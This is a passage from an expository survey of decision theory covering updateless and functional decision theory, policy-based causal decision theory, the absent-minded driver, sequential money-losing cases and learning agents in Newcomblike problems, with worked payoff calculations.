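- A "mathematical intuition", which is a subroutine that estimates the probability M(X, Y, E) that the world-programs would run as E describes if S returned Y on input X.

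S returns the output Y that maximizes Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E). If the agent's preferences about one world do not depend on what happens in the others, U is a weighted sum of the utilities in each world, and the weights act as a prior that never changes. S uses the input to identify which of its outputs it is choosing, but the input does not make any world more or less probable. The probabilities in M express logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what a program will do when S knows the code but has not computed the result.

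Dai models counterfactual mugging with a short program. With the sides of the coin swapped to match Nesov's version, it runs as follows:

1. The agent starts with $100.
2. If the coin lands tails and S("tails") is "pay", subtract $100.
3. If the coin lands heads and Omega's forecast of S("tails") is "pay", add $10,000.

Each side of the coin has weight one half, and utility is the final balance. Suppose S receives the input "tails" and Omega's forecasts are always right. If S returns "pay", the balance is $0 after tails and $10,100 after heads, an average of $5,050. If S refuses, the balance is $100 either way. S therefore pays. It counts the heads run because that run contains a forecast of the output it is choosing.

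This works only if the mathematical intuition detects the connection. Suppose Omega runs a program S₁ that computes the same function as S using different code. If the intuition treats S₁'s output as fixed, paying just costs $50 on average, and S does not pay. One critic therefore worried that the theory begs the question against CDT, because whoever writes the world-program decides which computations count as the agent's. Dai answers that the intuition should find such connections itself, but leaves open how it could do so and how to translate a person's preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

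### Learning without updating

Dai's second example shows that an agent can learn without ever revising its prior. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and a program draws them one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, it calls S with the list of colours so far. S returns a probability x that the next ball is red, and scores log₂ x if it is red and log₂(1 − x) if it is white. All 10! draw orders have equal weight.

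Consider what S should return after one red ball. The orders that begin with a white ball never call S with this input, so its output makes no difference to them. Among the orders that begin with a red ball, the next ball is red in 4/9 of cases. S therefore maximises

4/9 · log₂ x + 5/9 · log₂(1 − x),

which is highest at x = 4/9. An agent that updated on the first draw would give the same answer. It would also have set the probability of the other orders to zero and scaled up the rest, but scaling every option's value by the same amount does not change which is best.

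In Dai's sample run, the first three predictions are 0.5, 0.444 and 0.375, and the predictions fall to zero once all five red balls have been drawn. The total score is about −7.98. Any order of colours would give the same score, because the 252 possible colour sequences are equally likely, so the probabilities that S assigns to the colours drawn always multiply to 1/252.

As in the oil company's case, updating is a shortcut that works because each output affects only the worlds that fit its input. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent that chooses policies can always behave as if it had updated, but the reverse does not hold.

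AlephNeil's *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010) reduces the theory to choosing the strategy with the highest unconditional expected utility. This seems to give the wrong answer in the Smoking Lesion problem, which has the same structure as the case of the parasite and the kitten. A lesion causes cancer and also makes people want to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. Smokers get cancer more often under the prior, so a policy of smoking looks bad. AlephNeil replies that the lesion could produce this correlation only by writing part of the agent's code in advance. Since updateless decision theory treats the agent as choosing all of its code, the agent should disregard the correlation and smoke. A commenter felt that this reframing was close to cheating. It does mean that the verdict comes from how one models the lesion, and the expected-utility formula contributes little.

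### UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1

In 2010 Dai found a flaw in the original algorithm, now known as UDT 1.0, and proposed UDT 1.1 to correct it. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, defines both versions in the same notation. On input X, a UDT 1.0 agent returns the output Y with the highest value of

EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E).

A UDT 1.1 agent sets its input aside at first. It finds the policy π with the highest value of

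EU(π) = Σ_E M(π, E) · U(E),

where M(π, E) is the probability that the world-programs would run as E describes if the agent followed π. Only then does it look at its input X and return π(X).

The two versions can differ when the best output on one input depends on the output on another. In Dai's example, Omega copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy then chooses A or B without communicating with the other. Each receives $10 if their choices differ and nothing otherwise.

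A UDT 1.0 agent that sees the number 1 has to estimate what returning A would imply about the copy that sees the number 2. If it thinks both copies will choose the same letter, it expects $0 from either option. If it thinks they will choose different letters, it expects $10 from either option. Either way the options tie, so it breaks the tie with some rule, such as taking the first letter in the alphabet. The other copy reasons in the same way and uses the same rule, so both choose A and get nothing.

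A UDT 1.1 agent compares four policies:

| Choice on seeing 1 | Choice on seeing 2 | Payoff to each copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two policies tie for best, but both copies break the tie before looking at their numbers, so they settle on the same policy. If they settle on the third policy, the first copy chooses A and the second chooses B.

A second game rewards matching answers. Someone tosses a fair coin, shows the agent the result and lets it ask for $10 or $20. A predictor simulates what the agent would have asked for after the other result, and the agent gets the money only if the two answers agree. Suppose a UDT 1.0 agent thinks it would have asked for $20 after the other result with probability q, whatever it asks for now. Asking for $20 is worth 20q and asking for $10 is worth 10(1 − q), so the agent asks for $10 if q is below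 1/3. If its estimate of q is that low after either result, it asks for $10 in both cases, which confirms the low estimate. A UDT 1.1 agent compares whole policies and always asks for $20.

A UDT 1.0 agent would also ask for $20 if it assumed that its answers on different inputs always match. But that assumption makes it fail in the game with two copies, where the answers have to differ.

### Whether a better intuition would be enough

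Both failures depend on what the agent believes about its own outputs, so one possible reply is that UDT 1.0 only needs a better mathematical intuition. For the game with two copies, a defender of UDT 1.0 constructed one that makes these predictions:

| Input | If S returns A | If S returns B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The copies choose A and B | Both choose B |
| 2 | Both choose A | The copies choose A and B |

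A UDT 1.0 agent with this intuition returns A on input 1 and B on input 2, and each copy gets $10. The predictions are also correct, in the sense that changing one output while leaving the other alone would have the result shown. The defender proved that UDT 1.0 agents will win this game with any intuition whose predictions are certain and correct about both what actually happens and the effect of changing a single output.

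Critics replied that the defender had built the intuition to fit an answer already known to be correct. A real mathematical intuition would be a general algorithm that works out what follows from a world-program. Nothing in this game favours the outcome (A, B) over (B, A), so that algorithm should be uncertain which will happen.

The game with $10 and $20 reveals another problem. Suppose the intuition predicts that the agent will ask for $10 after either result, and that changing just one answer would leave the agent with nothing. This intuition meets all three of the defender's conditions, but the agent gets only $10. The conditions guarantee only that the agent could not do better by changing a single output, which is true of the best policy but can also be true of worse ones. UDT 1.1 avoids this problem because it compares whole policies.

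UDT 1.1 requires a much longer search than UDT 1.0. With two possible actions and 100 possible inputs, a UDT 1.1 agent must compare 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, policies, whereas a UDT 1.0 agent compares two actions each time it receives an input. McAllister notes that a UDT 1.1 agent can do the calculation once and remember the result, since the result does not depend on the input. UDT 1.1 ensures coordination only between agents with the same code and preferences.

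### UDT 2: choosing a program and when to stop thinking

A policy specifies what an agent will do but not how long it will take to decide. *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”* reposts a case that Dai sent to a mailing list in January 2011, in which decision time matters. Two UDT agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. Agent A has 10¹⁰⁰ computing steps, and agent B has vastly more. While working out the consequences of its options, B is likely to simulate A and learn A's move. It then treats that move as fixed and defects.

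Dai thinks that A should instead turn itself into a program K. K simulates the original versions of both agents and cooperates only if both become K within a time limit. If B proves that A will become K, B can also prove that A will defect unless B becomes K in time. B then does best by becoming K too, and both cooperate.

UDT 2 is Dai's attempt at a general theory that would recommend this. The agent chooses which program to become and how long to think before becoming it. Its mathematical intuition runs continuously, but the agent interrupts it at intervals to ask, for every possible program T, what would follow if the agent became T at that moment. The agent then runs whichever program has the highest expected utility. One option is a program that keeps thinking and asks again later.

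In the game with two copies, both agents could turn themselves into a program that returns A on input 1 and B otherwise, so UDT 2 can solve the game without an instruction to set the input aside. But each copy must still believe that if it becomes this program, the other is likely to do so too. UDT 2 therefore relies on the mathematical intuition to connect the copies' choices, much as UDT 1.0 did.

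Dai also gives two versions of Newcomb's problem in which the outcome depends on how the agent reaches its decision:

- Omega simulates the agent for 10¹⁰⁰ steps and predicts one-boxing only if the simulation takes one box within that time. The real agent has 10²⁰⁰ free steps. An agent that uses most of them before taking one box loses the million, although its choice is the one Omega rewards.
- Omega spends 10¹⁰⁰ steps predicting which of a million boxes the agent will choose, and puts $1 million in every box except that one. The agent has slightly longer to decide. No box is better than any other in itself, and what matters is whether the agent's computation is hard to predict.

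Two agents with the same policy can be treated differently, so choosing the best map from inputs to outputs is not always enough. UDT 2 allows for this in principle, but Dai never defined it precisely and was "not very happy" with it.

### Functional decision theory

Dai's algorithm leaves the mathematical intuition to work out what depends on the agent's output. Yudkowsky and Soares instead use a graph in which one node represents the output of the agent's decision function, with arrows running from it to everything that depends on that output. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, an Oxford thesis, gives a simplified form of their formula:

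V(a) = Σₒ P(o | do(F = a)) · u(o),

where o is an outcome and F is the output of the decision function. A CDT agent would intervene on its own physical act. An FDT agent intervenes on F, which also changes what its twin does and what any accurate predictor forecasts.

MacDermott and colleagues point out that FDT in its original form, like UDT 1.0, selects an action for the current observation rather than a whole policy. An FDT agent can therefore fail in the game with two copies for the same reason as a UDT 1.0 agent, unless its graph shows how outputs on different inputs are related. They treat FDT as choosing a whole policy, which removes the difficulty.

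The graph is hard to draw. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma who makes the same move as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite move otherwise. The graph should show that the opponent's move depends partly on the agent's algorithm and partly on chance. An agent would have to discover this from a molecular description of the world, even if the opponent's program was in an unfamiliar language or used only a rough model of the agent, and nobody has a general method for doing so.

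Schwarz emphasises that an FDT agent has to suppose a great deal when it considers an option. To work out what would happen if FDT recommended two-boxing, it must imagine every FDT agent in history taking two boxes. If FDT in fact recommends one-boxing, this supposition is also impossible, because a mathematical function cannot give an output other than the one it gives. Barnett objects that in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so one could "prove" that the rejected action leads to any outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a technical problem, because people seem able to reason sensibly about such suppositions.

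### Policy-based causal decision theory

Barnett tries to keep the advantages of choosing policies while using only physical causes. In policy-based CDT, the graph contains a node for the agent's policy, which causes both the agent's act and any prediction of it. The value of an action is

V(a) = Σₒ P(o | do(policy = π_a)) · u(o),

where π_a means being the kind of agent that takes action a in the present problem. In Newcomb's problem, being the kind of agent that takes one box causes the predictor to put in the million, so the agent takes one box.

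For this to work, the policy must exist before the prediction. Barnett identifies the policy with the earliest physical object that faithfully carries out the agent's decision procedure. For a program, this could be its original source code, even if somebody first wrote it on paper.

Under this definition, whether two agents cooperate can depend on their history. Suppose a professor writes an exact decision algorithm on a whiteboard, and two students each build an agent from it. The writing on the whiteboard is the policy of both agents, so both cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose instead that the professor asks the students to use whichever decision theory they like, and they happen to write identical programs. Each agent's policy begins with its own student's design and has no effect on the other agent, so both defect. An FDT agent cooperates in both cases because the programs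 compute the same function. Barnett's theory avoids impossible suppositions, but its agents lose the benefits of cooperation when their similarity has no suitable common cause.

Barnett also argues that the agent should ignore observations it makes after choosing its policy but before acting. In counterfactual mugging, this means the agent should ignore the result of the coin toss and pay.

An agent that follows the best plan may also need to allow for its own past mistakes. Barnett describes a gym membership that costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent. Anyone who registered in advance gets a $100 discount, but the agent does not remember whether it registered. If the probability that it registered is p, the expected net value of joining is 100p − 50 dollars, so it should join only if p is at least 1/2. The best complete plan was to register and then join, and an agent that simply followed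 this plan would join regardless of p. Barnett avoids this by letting policies differ only in what they prescribe for the present problem. But Barnett also treats the agent's observations as part of the problem, so the copies numbered 1 and 2 face different problems, and the theory has the same difficulty as UDT 1.0.

### Updatelessness and dependence as separate choices

MacDermott and colleagues describe all these theories as answers to two questions. One is whether the agent evaluates an action after taking its observations into account, or evaluates a policy without doing so. The other is what the agent counts as depending on its choice. An evidential theory counts everything that the choice is evidence for, a causal theory counts its physical effects, and a functional theory also counts its logical effects. Combining the answers gives six theories:

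| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, theories that update on what the agent sees choose differently from theories that do not, whatever they count as dependence. An agent that chooses a policy but still updates on seeing a full box will regard the million as certain and take both boxes, so choosing a policy is not enough by itself to make an agent take only one.

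Policies also help make the problem coherent. If the predictor forecasts the agent's actual choice, an agent can make every forecast wrong by taking one box when the second box is empty and both when it is full. This problem doesn't arise if the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing two full boxes, because that forecast depends on the agent's policy and not on the choice the agent later makes.

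The entry for updateless CDT in the last column depends on what one takes the policy to be. MacDermott and colleagues treat it as the agent's compiled program, the runnable version that a computer makes from the source code. Changing one agent's compiled program has no physical effect on the agent's copy, so the agent defects. If the policy were the shared source code, as Barnett proposes, changing it would affect both agents and they would cooperate.

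The same disagreement appears in a blackmail case from Soares and Fallenstein. A researcher who has an agent's original source code can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. After the researcher obtains the code, but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, the agent can rewrite itself so that it will never pay.

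A CDT agent thinks it can no longer affect the forecast. It assigns some probability p to receiving the threat, and expects to lose 150p million dollars if it rewrites itself and 100p million if it does not. It therefore leaves itself unchanged. Soares and Fallenstein argue that even an updateless form of CDT would pay, which is why they think a decision theory must take logical effects into account. Barnett replies that the original source code is the agent's policy, and that it causes both the forecast and the agent's later behaviour, so a policy of paying costs $100 million and a policy of refusing costs nothing.

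MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT may be an adequate substitute for FDT. Updateless EDT needs only the probabilities of outcomes given different policies, which an agent could estimate by observing others like itself. Nobody has yet explained how an FDT agent could discover logical effects by observation or experiment. The two theories seem to disagree only in cases such as the Smoking Lesion, which some philosophers consider poorly defined. Dai intended UDT to be evidential, but MacDermott and colleagues prefer to group it with FDT because it appears to recommend smoking in the Smoking Lesion.

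## The same choice met many times: one policy or a sequence of choices

An agent may face the same decision repeatedly, either because the situation recurs or because the agent has forgotten facing it before. It can settle on one rule for every occasion or decide afresh each time. These approaches can conflict even without a predictor.

### The absent-minded driver

The standard example comes from *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997). A man in a bar is planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a dangerous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he drives past both, he will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look identical, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other.

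Any policy has to treat the two junctions alike. Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1, but he can do better by choosing at random. If he continues with probability p at each junction, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². The policy is worth

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Choosing at random can beat every fixed rule here only because the driver may face two situations on one trip without being able to tell them apart. Piccione and Rubinstein call this absentmindedness.

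Now suppose he reaches a junction while following this plan. He always reaches the first junction and reaches the second on two trips out of three, so over many trips 3/5 of his visits to a junction are to the first. Let α be his probability of being at the first junction. If he reconsiders p, both for this junction and for any later one, he expects

α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p),

which is highest at p = (7α − 3)/(6α). With α = 3/5, this gives p = 1/3. In the bar he planned to continue two times in three, and now he wants to exit two times in three. Yet his tastes are the same and he has learned nothing new, since he always knew that he would reach a junction. The only value of p that survives this kind of review is 4/9, and that policy is worth only about 1.19.

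If he cannot randomise, his reasoning is circular. If he planned to continue, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either junction, so exiting is worth 2 and continuing 1. But if he planned to exit, he must be at the first junction, where exiting is worth nothing.

### Beliefs about where one is

The probability α is a self-locating belief, meaning a belief about where one is in a world whose layout one may already know. Counting visits over many trips gives α = 1/(1 + p). Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a method that splits each complete journey's prior probability equally among the junctions on it. This gives α = 1 − p/2, or 2/3 under the plan.

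Counting visits is a form of thirding, and the second method is called halving. The names come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters toss a fair coin and wake a sleeper once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of any earlier waking. Thirders give heads a probability of 1/3, and halvers give it 1/2.

Piccione and Rubinstein point out that a halver can lose money in a problem of this form. Each time she wakes, someone offers her a bet that wins $1.10 after heads and loses $1 after tails. Taken alone, the bet seems to be worth 5 cents, so she accepts. But after tails she accepts twice and loses $2, so she loses 45 cents on average.

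However, the halver loses only because she considers each bet in isolation. If she treats accepting now as evidence that she accepts at every waking, as EDT recommends, she sees the $2 loss and refuses. A thirder who follows EDT makes the opposite mistake. Offered a bet that loses $3 after heads and wins $1 at each waking after tails, she values it at 1/3 × (−$3) + 2/3 × $2, or about 33 cents, and accepts. Before the experiment, the policy of accepting has an expected loss of 50 cents. She counts tails twice, by giving it extra probability and by adding up both bets.

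The driver's problem works the same way. A CDT driver treats whatever he does at the other junction as fixed. Suppose he expects to follow the plan and is a thirder, so α = 3/5. Exiting is worth 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Continuing is worth 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1, which is also 8/5. Neither action is better, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. A halver would value exiting at 4/3 and continuing at 5/3, so he would abandon the plan.

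An EDT driver treats a change in p as applying at both junctions, and his self-locating beliefs change with it. If he is a halver, each journey keeps its prior probability, so he maximises 4p − 3p², as he did in the bar. If he is a thirder, he maximises (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), in which journeys that reach both junctions count twice.

| Decision theory | Self-locating belief | Chosen p | Value judged from the bar |
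|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Thirding | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| CDT | Halving | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| EDT | Thirding | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| EDT | Halving | 0.67 | 1.33 |

The two pairings that agree with the plan are therefore CDT with thirding and EDT with halving. The review that led to 4/9 mixed the two theories, because it changed the action at both junctions but held α fixed.

Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the best policy always passes the test for CDT with thirding. As in the Bomb case with a simulation, worse policies may pass it too. Suppose the first exit is worth 1, the second 0 and the motel 2. Always continuing is best. But a CDT driver who expects always to exit will conclude that he is at the first junction and that if he continued, he would exit at the second and get 0, so he exits. An EDT driver who is a halver compares the two policies as wholes and continues.

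### What the driver can decide at a junction

*The Absent-Minded Driver* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) argues that there is no paradox, because at a junction the driver can decide only what to do there, and he can coordinate his choices only before setting out. Piccione and Rubinstein reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997) that the driver will face identical circumstances at the next junction, so a change of mind now may well be evidence of a change of mind later. They also discuss Itzhak Gilboa's proposal to treat the driver as two separate agents, either of whom may be called on first. That game has an equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues, for an average payoff of 2. A real driver could not achieve this, because he cannot tell which of the two agents he is.

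A driver can also value a bet differently on the road than in the bar without being inconsistent. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) gives an example with $30 lottery tickets that pay $100 if the trip ends at the far end of the road. The chance of continuing at each junction is one half. In the bar or at the first junction, a ticket wins with probability 1/4, so it is a bad buy. At the second junction it wins with probability 1/2, so it is a good buy. A passenger who cannot tell the junctions apart and buys a ticket at each one they reach gains $5 on average, so buying on the road is a good policy.

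In a LessWrong post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Wei Dai applies updateless decision theory by writing the trip as a world-program that calls the agent's program, S, at each junction with a fresh random string. S returns "exit" for a third of the possible strings because that maximises the average payoff. It never calculates the probability of being at the first junction. One commenter found this unsatisfying, since it seems a rational driver should be able to use that probability.

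### Sequences the agent remembers

Most agents remember what they have done, and their past actions can then be evidence about the world. Everitt and colleagues ask whether the actions they plan to take should count as evidence as well. Let h be the history of actions and observations so far, π the agent's policy, a = π(h) its next action and e the observation that follows. The value of the policy is

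V(h) = Σₑ P(e) · [u(e) + V(h, a, e)],

where V is zero once the agent's lifetime is over. The theories differ in the probability they use for P(e):

| Theory | Probability of the next observation |
|---|---|
| Action-evidential | P(e given h and a) |
| Policy-evidential | P(e given h, a and all later actions under π) |
| Causal | P(e given h and do(a)) |

EDT therefore has two sequential versions, which agree when only one choice remains. CDT has only one, because intervening on a later action provides no evidence about what happens before it. Under all three theories, the agent plans backwards from its final choice. A policy qualifies only if the agent would still choose each action when the time comes to take it.

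Everitt and colleagues extend their story of the parasite and the kitten to separate the two versions of EDT. The infection rate, petting habits and payoffs stay the same, but a doctor can now cure the parasite for a fee of 4. Without the doctor, an infected agent meets a kitten 20% of the time and a healthy agent always meets one. Both versions recommend leaving the kitten alone.

An action-evidential agent that skips the doctor assigns probability 0.4 to falling ill without meeting a kitten and 0.6 to meeting one. If it meets a kitten and leaves it alone, it has a 1/21 chance of being infected. Skipping the doctor is therefore worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21), or about −4.3, so the agent pays the fee. A policy-evidential agent already treats its plan not to pet the kitten as evidence that it is healthy, so it values skipping the doctor at about −3.5 and does not go.

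This result depends on a meaningless second action that the model requires of agents that meet no kitten. The action is "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and only "no" fits the policy, so conditioning on the policy excludes half of the infected agents that meet no kitten. Without this action, skipping the doctor is worth about −5.1 and the policy-evidential agent pays for the doctor too. If the agent instead conditions on being the kind of agent that would leave a kitten alone, whether or not it meets one, skipping the doctor is worth −2. Conditioning on a whole policy is therefore ambiguous until someone specifies what the policy prescribes for situations that never arise.

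Policy-evidential theory is also not updateless. In a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent may look into the opaque box first, the theory values the policy of looking and then taking one box at $990,000. But the policy does not qualify, because the agent would not follow it after seeing a full box and would take both boxes instead. The agent therefore chooses not to look. The same requirement, that the agent would follow the policy, stops the agent from trying to make rain less likely by planning to do something very improbable if it rains.

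### Sequences that lose money

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2021) argue that someone can exploit a CDT agent with two offers in a row. Schwarz's *More troublesome sequential choices* describes their case, the Adversarial Offer with an opt-out. The agent can first pay $0.20 to avoid the rest of the game. If it does not pay, it may buy one of two boxes for $1 or buy neither. A reliable predictor has put $3 in each box that she expected the agent not to buy.

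The predictor can have predicted the purchase of at most one box, so at least one box contains $3. Whatever the agent believes about the prediction, it must therefore assign some box at least a 1/2 probability of containing $3. Under CDT, buying that box has an expected value of at least $0.50, so the agent buys it. But if the predictor identifies the purchased box 90% of the time, that box contains $3 only 10% of the time, and buying it loses $0.70 on average. An agent that foresees this will pay the $0.20 at the start to opt out. It could have kept the money by declining the opt-out and buying nothing, as an EDT agent would.

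Schwarz replies that this version of CDT uses the wrong probabilities. He thinks an option is rational only if it still looks best once the agent has decided on it. No option passes this test, because a box looks empty once the agent has decided to buy it, and both boxes look full once the agent has decided to buy neither. The agent should therefore remain undecided. If the predictor cannot foresee how the indecision ends, the agent can expect to make a profit, and it has no reason to pay the $0.20.

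If the predictor can foresee the outcome, this version of CDT has no stable recommendation. Schwarz suggests that buying nothing is intuitively better than buying a box, or that no option is required or forbidden. He sees nothing very wrong with paying $0.20 to guard against making a foolish purchase. However, a predictor with the agent's full program could also foresee how the agent breaks ties, so the theory gives the least guidance for dealing with the kind of predictor most relevant here.

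Dmitri Gallow presents a harder case for causalists in *Escaping the Cycle*. Three boxes, A, B and C, are arranged in a cycle. A predictor leaves empty the box she expects the agent to end up with, then puts $100 in the next box and a bill for $100 in the one after that. She is right 80% of the time and makes each possible mistake 10% of the time. The agent picks a box and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one.

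Suppose the agent picks A. If the predictor expected A or B, then B is worth $100 more than A. If she expected C, B is worth $200 less. The agent can only end up with A or B, so the chance that she expected C is 10% whether or not it swaps. Swapping is worth 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $200 = $70, so a CDT agent pays $60 for it. But the box it ends up with is worth $0 on average, so it loses $60 on average, even though it could have picked B for free at the start.

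Gallow defends the swap by comparing it to a tragedy of the commons within one person. Separate people can each act rationally and still ruin a shared resource, and an agent that cannot bind its future choices may likewise harm itself through a series of rational choices. Schwarz doubts the comparison, because tragedies of the commons do not arise among agents who all care only about the same total. He thinks the case is closer to Newcomb's problem, because the predictor foresees the swap and puts a bill for $100 in a CDT agent's first box, but leaves an EDT agent's first box empty. On either view, the agent still loses $60. A policy of keeping whichever box it picks would avoid the loss, but a CDT agent will not follow that policy once it has picked a box.

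Arif Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance, which Schwarz discusses in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, uses a similar conflict to challenge the dominance argument for two-boxing. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if a highly reliable predictor expected one-boxing. After choosing, but before seeing what the opaque box holds, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right.

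| Sequence of choices | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet that she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet that she was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet that she was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet that she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

At the betting stage, the agent should clearly bet that the predictor was right. But both sequences that end with this bet are dominated. For example, taking one box and then betting that the predictor was right always pays $50 less than taking both boxes and betting that the predictor was wrong. Ahmed concludes that causalists who accept dominated sequences have no good reason to reject dominated acts like one-boxing.

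Schwarz answers that an agent controls only its present choice and should treat its future choices like someone else's. On this view, what it should do depends on whether it makes both choices at once. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, he adds the option of choosing between one and two boxes by tossing a coin that the predictor cannot foresee. A CDT agent choosing a whole plan would toss the coin and bet that the predictor was wrong, for an expected $75. On Schwarz's preferred form of CDT, an agent choosing step by step takes one box and then bets that the predictor was right, for $125. Choosing a whole policy can therefore make a CDT agent poorer, because it still treats the forecast as fixed when it compares policies.

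### Repeated Newcomb problems and learning agents

In a comment on *Formalising decision theory is hard* (Finnveden, 2019), Vanessa Kosoy argues that decision theory should start from repeated cases. Philosophers usually give the agent a model of its situation and ask what it should do. A real agent has to learn its model, and what it can learn determines which kinds of model make sense. If an agent faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly, Kosoy says, any reinforcement learning algorithm (one that learns by trial and error from rewards) will settle on one-boxing because one-boxing makes money. The agent will come to believe that taking one box causes the money to appear.

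Repetition can also change the problem itself. Suppose the predictor expects the agent to do whatever it did last time. Taking one box in this round then costs the agent $1,000 and puts $1 million in the next round's opaque box. Even a CDT agent that understands this will take one box, as long as a dollar in the next round is worth more to it than a tenth of a cent now. It does so for the sake of future rounds, which Nozick's story does not include.

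The policy a learner settles on also depends on what the predictor forecasts. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) considers environments that respond to the agent's policy, including the probabilities with which it randomises. In one example, an autonomous car tries careful and aggressive driving on randomly chosen days. Other drivers cannot tell which kind of day it is, so careful driving looks good. Once drivers know that such cars are always careful, they may start cutting in front of them.

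In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the agent takes only the opaque box with probability x, and the predictor fills that box with the same probability. The opaque box contains 10 if filled, and the other box always contains 5.

| | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Taking one box on a given round | 10x |
| Taking both boxes on a given round | 10x + 5 |
| Following the policy | 5 + 5x |

The best policy is to take one box every time, which earns 10 per round. But a learner that estimates a value for each action and occasionally experiments will find that taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, whatever its current policy. It therefore takes both boxes more often, and its average reward falls towards 5.

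Bell and colleagues prove that such a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one whose every action is best given that the agent follows that policy. The proof assumes that the learner eventually almost always picks the action it values most, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles down. Two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy in this version of Newcomb's problem. If the learner stops experimenting too early, its estimates for untried actions may stay wrong. The theorem then guarantees only that all the actions it keeps taking are equally good, so the learner could get stuck on one-boxing.

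Ratifiability is close to the test a CDT driver applies at a junction, where he asks whether either action is better given his policy. The driver's best policy always passes that test because he makes the choice at both junctions. In this Newcomb problem, the learner does not choose the forecast, so the best policy can fail the test.

A ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds smoothly to the agent's probabilities, but a learner may never reach it. In Death in Damascus, an agent chooses between two cities and dies if Death has predicted its choice. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes whichever action currently looks best cannot settle on this policy. Bell and colleagues also construct a problem in which learners that randomise more smoothly almost surely never settle. In their experiments with a form of rock-paper-scissors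 where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −10, learners kept cycling between the three moves.

These results limit Kosoy's claim without refuting it. Bell and colleagues note that Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary learning problem if the predictor forecasts the actual action with a fixed accuracy and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably. If the predictor is accurate enough, the learner will find that one-boxing earns more on average and settle on it. A learner can also succeed against a predictor that reads its probabilities if it assigns values to whole policies instead of single actions. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work on such learners, which settle on the policy with the highest expected reward among those they consider. How practical this would be in large environments is an open question.

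Abram Demski, replying to Kosoy, agrees that learning and decision-making belong together but doubts that repetition covers every case. An agent that knows it is facing its last Newcomb problem has no future rewards to protect, so it takes both boxes, and a predictor that foresees this leaves the opaque box empty. The agent's choice in the round before can't improve the last round, so it takes both boxes there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Something similar happens if the rounds are so far apart that the agent hardly cares about the next one. Kosoy replies that such an agent prefers money now, so it should take both boxes. Demski objects that the same agent would still want to commit in advance to one-boxing in later rounds, which makes it dynamically inconsistent.

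Counterfactual mugging poses a more basic problem for learning. An agent that hears Omega's request can observe what happens when it pays or refuses, but Kosoy sees no way for it to learn from experience that Omega's payments depend on what it would have done after the other result of the toss. If the agent could make commitments that Omega can see, it could observe this connection. Demski worries that the agent might commit itself before it knows enough and be permanently worse off. Kosoy would make the commitments expire after a finite time, and is not convinced that every sophisticated agent should be able to solve counterfactual mugging.

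## An agent that can compute its own predictor

An updateless agent does not update on its observations when it chooses a policy, but it can still learn by calculating, and it may be able to calculate the prediction of its own choice. This ability led the stronger agent to defect in Wei Dai's Prisoner's Dilemma between agents with unequal computing power, and it costs an agent a million dollars in one version of Newcomb's problem.

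### Agent simulates predictor

Gary Drescher proposed this version, "agent simulates predictor", in 2010. The predictor has too little computing power to run the agent's program, so it relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power. The agent follows updateless decision theory and has enough computing power to simulate the predictor completely.

Before choosing, the agent runs the simulation and finds out whether the opaque box is full. The agent then assigns probability 1 to the forecast, whichever choice it imagines making. Taking both boxes looks $1,000 better, so the agent takes both. The predictor can foresee this without following the agent's calculation in detail, so it leaves the opaque box empty. Both sides predict correctly and the agent gets $1,000, while an agent without the computing power to simulate the predictor might have gotten $1 million.

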